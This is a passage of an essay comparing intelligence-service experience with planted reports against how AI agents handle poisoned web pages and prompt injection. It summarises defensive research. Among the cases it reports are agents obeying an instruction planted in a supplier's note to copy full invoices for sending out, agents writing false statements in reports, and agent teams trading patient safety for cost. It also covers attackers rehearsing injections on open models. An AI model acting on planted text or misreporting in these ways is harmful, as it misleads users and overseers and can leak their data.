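The two small models, Llama and phi4, treated copies as confirmation, and the note did not significantly change their answers. Gemini Flash accepted almost any claim after a single report. Gemini Pro was the most careful, but it accepted every false claim when the three reports used different words. An attacker can produce those different versions by asking a language model to rewrite the page.

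Models can give more weight to repetition than to the type of source. When Schuster and colleagues showed 13 models the same claim from one social media user twice, all of them favoured it over a conflicting claim from a government source. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) also reports that copied records shifted models' choices in all eight combinations of model and subject tested.

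All these models are small or fairly old, but GPT-5.5 made a related mistake with medical trials. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) showed it a paper on a migraine drug, followed by either a second paper from the same trial or a paper from a different trial. GPT-5.5 correctly identified which of the two came from an independent trial ten times out of ten. But when asked separately to weigh the evidence, it counted the second paper from the same trial as independent confirmation five times out of five. The results were the same for two other drugs. Three drugs are too few to establish a rate, but the error recurred across repeated calls, so it was not a random slip.

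Some newer models account almost perfectly for reports sharing a source if the prompt states exactly how the reports are related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65 per cent chance of being right. The prompt also gave the correlation between reports from the same source, where 0 means their errors are independent and 1 means they always agree. The researchers could then calculate how much weight three agreeing reports from one source should get, relative to one independent report.

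| Correlation between reports from one source | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

In the last row the three reports should count as exactly one report, but Haiku counted them as nearly three, a mistake that readers of Curveball's many reports could easily make. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right answer throughout. In a later test the researchers withheld some of the figures and described the correlation only in words. The two models then matched the exact answer in 319 and 435 of 998 cases, down from all 998. Part of this decline was unavoidable because they had less information. An agent reading the web usually has even less to go on, because nobody tells it which pages copied which.

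### Warnings, and the true reports they cost

A developer might warn the agent that some documents may be planted. These researchers tested narrower warnings, about repetition or shared origin, so their results are only indirect evidence of what a general warning would do. But the results show that a warning can make a model reject true reports along with false ones.

In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, the note that three copies came from one source cut Gemini Pro's acceptance of false claims from 76 per cent to zero, and its acceptance of true claims about invented people also fell to zero. If Gemini Pro had only been counting sources correctly, it would have accepted the three copies 64 per cent of the time, as it did a single report. Instead it treated the note as a sign that something was wrong. When the researchers falsely described three differently worded reports as rewrites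 of one story, acceptance fell from 100 to 36 per cent, so an attacker could use such notes to discredit genuine reports.

Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it perfectly, even when the reports were independent and the later ones should have counted. In those cases, their probabilities went from almost exactly right to off by about 21 percentage points (root mean square). The instruction helped Haiku when the reports were copies but harmed it when they were independent.

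The most successful instruction was the most specific. Krishna and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the identifier of each medical trial and told it to combine the evidence by trial. Without the instruction, on two further medical questions, the model wrongly counted a second paper from the same trial as independent four times out of five. With the instruction, it never made this mistake and still gave credit to the trial that was independent.

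Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let repetition influence them. These instructions reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original preference for the government source. Further training worked better. In one small model, it reduced the effect by up to 79 per cent when combined with a reminder about credibility.

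Based on these results, an instruction helps most when it comes with information about where the documents came from. Without that information, a reason for suspicion may mainly make the model trust everything less, as alertness to deception can do to human analysts.

### Combining answers from separate documents

Another defence has the model answer the question from each document alone, after which ordinary software picks the most common answer. One persuasive page can then affect only one vote. If the search returns nine documents and the honest ones all give the correct answer, an attacker needs to have written five of them to win. Fewer may be enough if the honest documents disagree with one another.

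The defence therefore assumes that the attacker controls only a minority of the search results. This is a strong assumption when pages take almost no effort to write. The attackers in PoisonedRAG planted five texts for each question to fill most or all of the search results. The same assumption failed for Germany in 1944, when MI5 controlled every German agent in Britain.

Even without an attacker, the number of documents is a poor guide to the number of sources. Metales and colleagues examined 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9 per cent were near-copies of an article from another outlet. They also simulated a news stream in which an attacker published each lie once and then copied it ten times. A rule that accepted any claim with at least three reports let in every lie but only a quarter of the true claims, because most true claims had fewer than three.

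Requiring two separate sources worked better, but it still let in 57 per cent of the lies when the copies were lightly edited, and it rejected the half of the true claims that came from a single source. The software that looked for copies missed 8 per cent of the lightly edited ones, and each one it missed looked like a new source. With ten copies, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57 per cent. When language models reworded the copies, the software recognised none of them.

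The researchers then tried comparing names, dates and figures instead of wording. Someone rewriting an article usually keeps these details, while a reporter covering the same event independently usually adds some, such as another witness. This method caught 91 per cent of the articles that phi4 had reworded and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. In a test on real articles with false claims inserted, the researchers showed the model only one report from each group of copies. Phi4 had previously accepted between 57 and 67 per cent of the false claims. It now accepted 9 per cent of those in plain copies, 14 per cent in reworded copies, and 34 per cent when the attacker had also invented new details. The two models in this test also accepted fewer true claims, by 2.4 and 10 percentage points.

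The method recognised only 17 per cent of the cases in which journalists had used the same source and added their own material. It also cannot detect two people who agree on a lie and write it up separately. Metales and colleagues call such collusion an open problem. The Twenty Committee did something similar when it stopped its double agents' reports from matching too closely.

### After a source is withdrawn

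The suicide-note experiment showed that people can keep believing a conclusion after the evidence for it is withdrawn. None of the experiments on copying, source records or source types tested whether a model revises its conclusion when a source it relied on is withdrawn.

Some results come close. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that settled the dispute between two sources, the six models in their comparison of source records chose correctly at least 96 per cent of the time. But the record supplied the right answer, whereas a notice that a source has lied only removes a reason for believing the wrong one. The models also saw the record together with the other evidence, before they had given an answer.

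A false report is harder to withdraw once a developer has trained a model on it. In the simulation by Metales and colleagues, a small model trained on only the first copy of each claim later reproduced 83 per cent of the lies about invented people. Training on all the copies raised this only to 86 per cent. Deleting the report from a collection of documents would not remove what the model had learned. If an agent only reads the report while answering, the user can delete it and ask again, provided the agent has not also saved the false claim in its notes.

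### Language models as intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies are starting to use language models for the analysis itself. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that the agency would build AI co-workers into its analytic software within a couple of years (Graves, 2026, *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*). He expected them to "help draft key judgments" and to compare drafts with the agency's standards.

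Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, worries most about what happens before an analyst starts to read, when a model preparing a morning brief chooses which reports to include and how to rank them. If the model works from a mistaken assumption, as Israeli analysts did in 1973, the analyst may never see the report that contradicts that assumption. Most experiments on source weighing do not measure this risk, because the researchers chose the documents. An agent that does its own research also chooses what to search for and when to stop, so a planted page could influence which other pages it reads.

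She wants agencies to treat these models somewhat like officers with security clearances. A counterintelligence officer would record which reports each model had read and which assessments it had helped write, and would recheck the model from time to time. If the model later proved unreliable, the agency would know which judgements to reopen, which American agencies could not easily work out after Curveball.

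Two articles in the June 2026 issue of *Studies in Intelligence* describe the problem from the analyst's side. Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University expects analysts to give too much weight to text that sounds authoritative, and to accept it uncritically when short of time. She also fears that using models will lead analysts to the most common interpretation, and that junior analysts will learn less if they consult a model instead of a mentor. Kenneth Malphurs, a senior CIA analyst, used a model to help write his own article. He found it quick at comparing and summarising texts, but it made everything "sound slightly more complete than it really was" and tended to write with authority rather than admit uncertainty. He was describing only one piece of writing, but these faults would be dangerous in an intelligence assessment.

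Pfaff recommends that analysts mark which parts of an assessment came from AI, and that agencies keep records they can audit after a mistake. She also suggests using several models so that analysts do not all converge on the same answer. But agreement between models may be weaker evidence than it looks. Shao and colleagues cite research in which larger and more accurate models tended to make the same errors, even when different companies built them.

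## Which intelligence lessons hold for AI agents and which fail

Intelligence services learned about planted reports from cases in which people wrote, read and acted on them. Each lesson therefore depends on some fact about those people or their opponents, such as how long an enemy had to wait to learn whether a lie had worked. A lesson should also hold for AI agents if the fact it depends on is true of them.

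### Counting origins instead of documents

Curveball's many reports deserved little more weight than a single report, because they all came from him. This follows from probability and depends little on human psychology, so it holds for AI agents too. It probably matters more for agents, because an attacker can copy a web page much faster than an intelligence service can recruit a second spy.

The lesson also applies when several agents rely on the same source. Suppose a factory asks models from three companies whether it is safe to restart a pump, and all three read the same pressure gauge. If the gauge is wrong, all three will probably approve. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) counts such a group as one source, however different the models are. It also counts separate databases as one source if they all derive from the same corrupted original. A developer who wants an independent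 check on the pump would therefore gain more from adding a second gauge than from adding a fourth model.

### Second opinions from other models

A second opinion helped an intelligence service when the second analyst had different evidence or assumptions. That wasn't always the case. In 2023, for example, Israel's Shin Bet and its military intelligence both misjudged Hamas. An AI agent's reviewer is often even less independent than a second analyst, because it is the same model with a different prompt.

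*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often such pairs fail together in an experiment with 18,000 tasks, in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran the same small open model, both failed in 90 per cent of the tasks in which at least one failed. The second agent may have inherited some of the first one's mistakes, but the link between their failures weakened significantly when the researchers switched one agent to a different model.

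Different models also share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, when chance would give 33 per cent. The overlap was larger for more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) puts the figure at 87 per cent for its questions. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of them right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent.

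Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The errors of nine models from seven developers had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even a thousand models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. Kohli roughly estimates that ten people would be equivalent to four to six independent votes on the same kinds of question.

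It is less clear how much a developer gains by choosing a model from another company. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 model judges to check product data, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 across families. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found no consistent difference between using a second model from the same company and using one from another company, as long as it was different from the first model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that a software company and its outside tester may share blind spots because they license the same model, even if they have separate staff, managers and budgets.

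A second opinion can reduce errors even when it tends to share the first one's mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 programs to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Yet when three programs voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131.

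Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts. A review by the model that wrote the material plus one by a different model found 56.7 per cent of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7 per cent. But this mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the best of the other models, so the improvement may have come from a more capable reviewer.

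These studies measured ordinary mistakes. An attacker can look for mistakes that many models share, so agreement between models is probably weaker evidence about a planted page than about a question of law.

### Labels at the point of action

Many of the CIA's warnings about Soviet double agents never reached the people who acted on the reports. In the State Department's review of Powell's speech, the warnings stayed visible, and the drafters acted on most of them. A warning therefore has to reach whoever acts on the report, and that person has to pay attention to it.

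Software can meet both conditions more reliably than officials did. CaMeL carries each label along and checks it before every action, so nobody has to remember the warning or decide whether to pass it on. A developer can still lose the label between two agents, as happened in the team that summarised job applicants.

Enforcement also works only against actions that a rule forbids. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), rules outside the model stopped all data theft and unauthorised changes, but they did not stop an agent from writing a false statement in a report it was allowed to write. Asking a person to approve only the most severe actions added nothing, because the rules had already blocked those. Reviewing actions that drew on untrusted text reduced the success rate of the remaining attacks from 23.1 to 8.7 per cent, but it required an average of 0.57 reviews for every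 harmless task.

### The person who approves an agent's actions

Many agents ask their user for permission before doing something consequential, which gives the user the role that a president or minister has in an intelligence system. But a leader can usually take time over a major decision, while a programmer's agent may ask for permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

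According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. In a better test, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

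An automated classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only six that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most requests with the classifier. The testers were also not working on their own files, and people may be more careful when their own files are at risk. Users seem to pay more attention to some decisions, since they reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but a plan at least shows the user what the agent intends to do overall.

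A request for a single action often leaves out the history that would show it to be dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then follows an instruction planted in a supplier's note and copies the full invoices into a file called report.csv. Later it asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

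They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied how much the volunteers saw.

| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% |

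The improvement between the last two rows may be due to chance. Volunteers in the last group took a median of 33 seconds per request, twice as long as those who saw only a description, and still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe ones. Real users see far fewer unsafe requests, so they will probably be less alert. When Hossain and colleagues let the tracking software behind their display block actions directly, unsafe outcomes for one agent fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent.

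Human approval is therefore a poor routine check on every action. It will probably work better for a few important decisions, if the person can see where the material came from. Secretary Powell's drafters had a similar advantage because State Department analysts had pointed them to specific claims.

### The price of suspicion

True and planted reports looked alike, so when services became more suspicious, they inevitably rejected genuine defectors and real war plans along with the false ones. AI agents and the people who supervise them have the same difficulty. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the volunteers who approved the fewest unsafe requests also approved the fewest legitimate ones.

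Wrongful refusals become a bigger problem when attacks are rare. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe, and an approver performs as well as the last group in the table, then out of 10,000 requests the approver will stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones. It will also refuse about 1,400 legitimate ones, which few users would tolerate for long.

Developers can reduce the burden of review by being more selective about what needs it. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, raising the severity threshold for human approval cut the number of reviews by a third without increasing the harm, but only while actions that drew on untrusted text still went to a reviewer. Suspecting material based on where it came from was more useful than suspecting everything, much as a specific instruction about medical trials helped models more than a general warning.

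### Naming someone to verify the whole

Dividing the work protected sources and helped keep leaders' wishes out of the analysis, but it also let each office assume that another had done the checking. Defense HUMINT, for example, left it to analysts to validate Curveball. This can happen whenever everyone has a defined part of a job and nobody is assigned to verify the result, which is how developers often build teams of AI agents.

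Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers all running the same model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told that the program should catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, since catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

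The teams gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other strong models and about 5 points or less for the two weakest. In the second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Tests of a single agent therefore did not show how a team running the same model would behave.

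The researchers had another model read the transcripts. The teams tested the finished program on real data less often, noticed less often that it would harm patients, and tried less often to fix the harm when they did notice. These three differences statistically account for 84 per cent of the safety gap on the sepsis job, but much less of the gap on the news job. Psychologists speak of diffusion of responsibility when bystanders each leave it to somebody else to help, and Srinivasan and colleagues apply the term to the agents.

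The researchers tried having agents review each other's work, giving them a group chat, and telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety, but none of these worked reliably. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write a document setting out what safety required of the whole system. The Israeli army's investigators reached a similar view about the night of 6 October 2023, when no single authority had all the warning signs.

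Nobody planted anything in these experiments, and all the models were versions of Claude. The teams' programs saved money by treating fewer patients, so the comparison is valid only if the single agent made the right choice between saving money and treating more patients. Still, the results are good evidence that agents in teams can rely on one another to do the checking, and a team that does this with its own program will probably do it with a suspicious document.

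### Attackers who can rehearse

A test loses value once the opponent learns it, as happened with the CIA's rule about KGB staff officers. An attacker can easily learn to get past an AI agent's defences by downloading an open model, or subscribing to a closed one, and rewriting a planted page until it fools the model.

Wartime deceivers had few attempts and slow feedback. The British had to wait for decrypted messages to learn how the Germans had interpreted a false report, and a clumsy lie could have exposed the double agent who sent it. That risk gave the Germans some protection. An attacker with a private copy of a model can fail a thousand times and lose very little, and the eventual victim never learns of the failed attempts.

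This kind of practice is most useful if the finished attack also works on other models. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested web pages that had reliably fooled one model on models from two other families with the same defences. The attacks succeeded 80 to 97 per cent of the time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 44 attacks beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model. Those attacks worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time.

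Other attacks transfer less well. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), text tuned on one model by an automatic search mostly failed outside that model's family. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, attacks tuned on Claude Opus 4.7 failed in all 720 attempts against newer Claude models protected by the classifier. They succeeded 5.8 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automatic reviewer. An attacker who practises on an old model may therefore be poorly prepared for a new one, at least until they can practise on that one too.

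Developers can also rehearse attacks. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes how OpenAI trains language models to attack its browser agent, then retrains the agent to resist the attacks that worked. No intelligence service could have practised on its own analysts at this scale. But developers should not count on an attacker having only one chance, as intelligence services sometimes could with their opponents.

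### Schneier's argument about the decision loop

The security specialist Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that AI agents are in a fundamentally worse position than earlier decision makers. Their October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, starts from the OODA loop, a description of decision-making that US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed for fighter pilots. A pilot observes, orients himself by working out what he is seeing, decides, acts and starts again. He got inside an opponent's loop by going through these steps faster than the opponent did.

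An agent goes through a similar loop, but on each pass it may read a page that an adversary wrote or use a tool that an adversary described. The adversary is then inside the loop without having to be fast. The developer can't simply shut him out, because agents are useful largely for their ability to read the open web. Schneier and Raghavan conclude that an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. A fast and smart agent cannot verify what it reads, a smart and secure one has to check everything slowly, and a fast and secure one has to have limited abilities.

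Intelligence services also had adversaries feeding them information as they worked. Zhomov decided what to tell the CIA and when. But his American contacts had about a month between envelopes to think, while an AI agent may read a page and act on it within seconds.

The tests of CaMeL partly support the argument, since the agents became more secure but completed fewer tasks. Schneier and Raghavan dismiss the use of separate models because, they say, it doubles the attack surface, but in those tests separating the planner from the reader stopped nearly all the attacks. A commenter on the essay objected more broadly that hospitals and governments are fairly reliable although they consist of unreliable people. Intelligence services divide their work partly to remain reliable when individuals are not.

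### Reports that give orders

Intelligence services could let their analysts read anything and worry only about whether the analysts would believe it. This is the clearest case of a lesson that fails for AI agents, because an agent may carry out an order it reads in a document, while an analyst would only study it.

NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant that an outsider can trick into misusing its powers.

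Limiting what an agent can do reduces the harm if it follows a stranger's instructions, but some risk remains. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes David C's advice that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The CIA never had to make a similar decision about whether to use human analysts to read letters.

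### A planner that never reads the report

Stalin and Churchill both read raw reports, and their advisers could hardly have stopped them. Even a leader who reads only summaries needs to know something about a subject to decide on it, so some of a planted report's content will reach him. A planner in a system like CaMeL, by contrast, can work without receiving any such content.

The nearest equivalent for a president would be a standing order, such as putting the air force on alert if satellites show crews fuelling enemy missiles. An enemy could not change this order by forging a letter, but could trigger it by pretending to fuel missiles. CaMeL's planner has the same weakness when its program depends on what a document says, as in the hotel booking example. The method also fails when the user wants the agent to read before deciding what to do, which is how presidents make most of their decisions.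 So agents can escape this human limitation only for tasks whose steps the planner can set out in advance.

### Starting again without a discredited report

People often keep believing a conclusion after the evidence for it has been discredited. With an AI agent, the user can delete the discredited document and ask again. The user can also run the request with and without each document to see which ones changed the answer. A model's answers to the same request vary somewhat, so each version needs several runs.

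Running the request again gives a fresh start only if the agent has kept nothing from the document. Schneier on Security warns that agents increasingly store their conversations, and that a summary of a conversation can include an attacker's instruction. Clearing the memory removes the instruction, but also everything useful the agent has learned about its user. A developer can make this choice easier by recording which documents each stored note came from, much as American analysts now have to cite their reports. Running the request again also cannot take back an email the agent has already sent.

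### Whether the comparison misleads

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* raises the most serious objection to comparing agents with people. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering. The Decoder replies that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits the way language models are built. If so, developers who draw on the history of deceived analysts might try to make agents warier when they should be changing the design.

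The objection is largely right about hidden orders. CaMeL gives the strongest protection against them, and its rules don't depend on any lesson from espionage. Human experience is still relevant, since an email that claims false authority has to be believable as well as technically effective.

The objection is much weaker for false content. If three web pages lead an agent to think that an insolvent supplier is financially sound, perfectly separating instructions from data would not prevent the mistake. A human reading the same pages might make it too. Several of the lessons also do not depend on human weakness. Three copies of one report would be poor confirmation even for a perfectly rational reader, and a test is less useful once the opponent has learned it, whoever applies it.

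| Lesson | Condition it depends on | Verdict for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Count origins, not documents | Copies repeat the same errors | Holds |
| Labels must reach the point of action | Whoever acts sees the label and has to respect it | Holds, and software can enforce it |
| Tests the opponent knows lose value | The opponent can learn the test and adapt | Holds more strongly |
| Suspicion has a price | True and planted reports look alike | Holds |
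| Name someone to verify the whole | Each member has only part of the job | Holds, on evidence from one family of models |
| A person should make the final decision | The person has time and knows the history | Holds for a few important decisions |
| A report can mislead but not command | The reader treats an order as evidence | Fails |
| The decision maker cannot avoid the report | Nobody can decide without knowing its content | Fails if the planner can set the steps in advance |
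| Deceivers have few attempts and slow feedback | Mistakes are costly and results come late | Fails |
| A second reader gives an independent opinion | The two readers make different mistakes | Fails for copies, holds partly for different models |
| A discredited report keeps its influence | The reader cannot forget it | Fails unless the agent has stored it |
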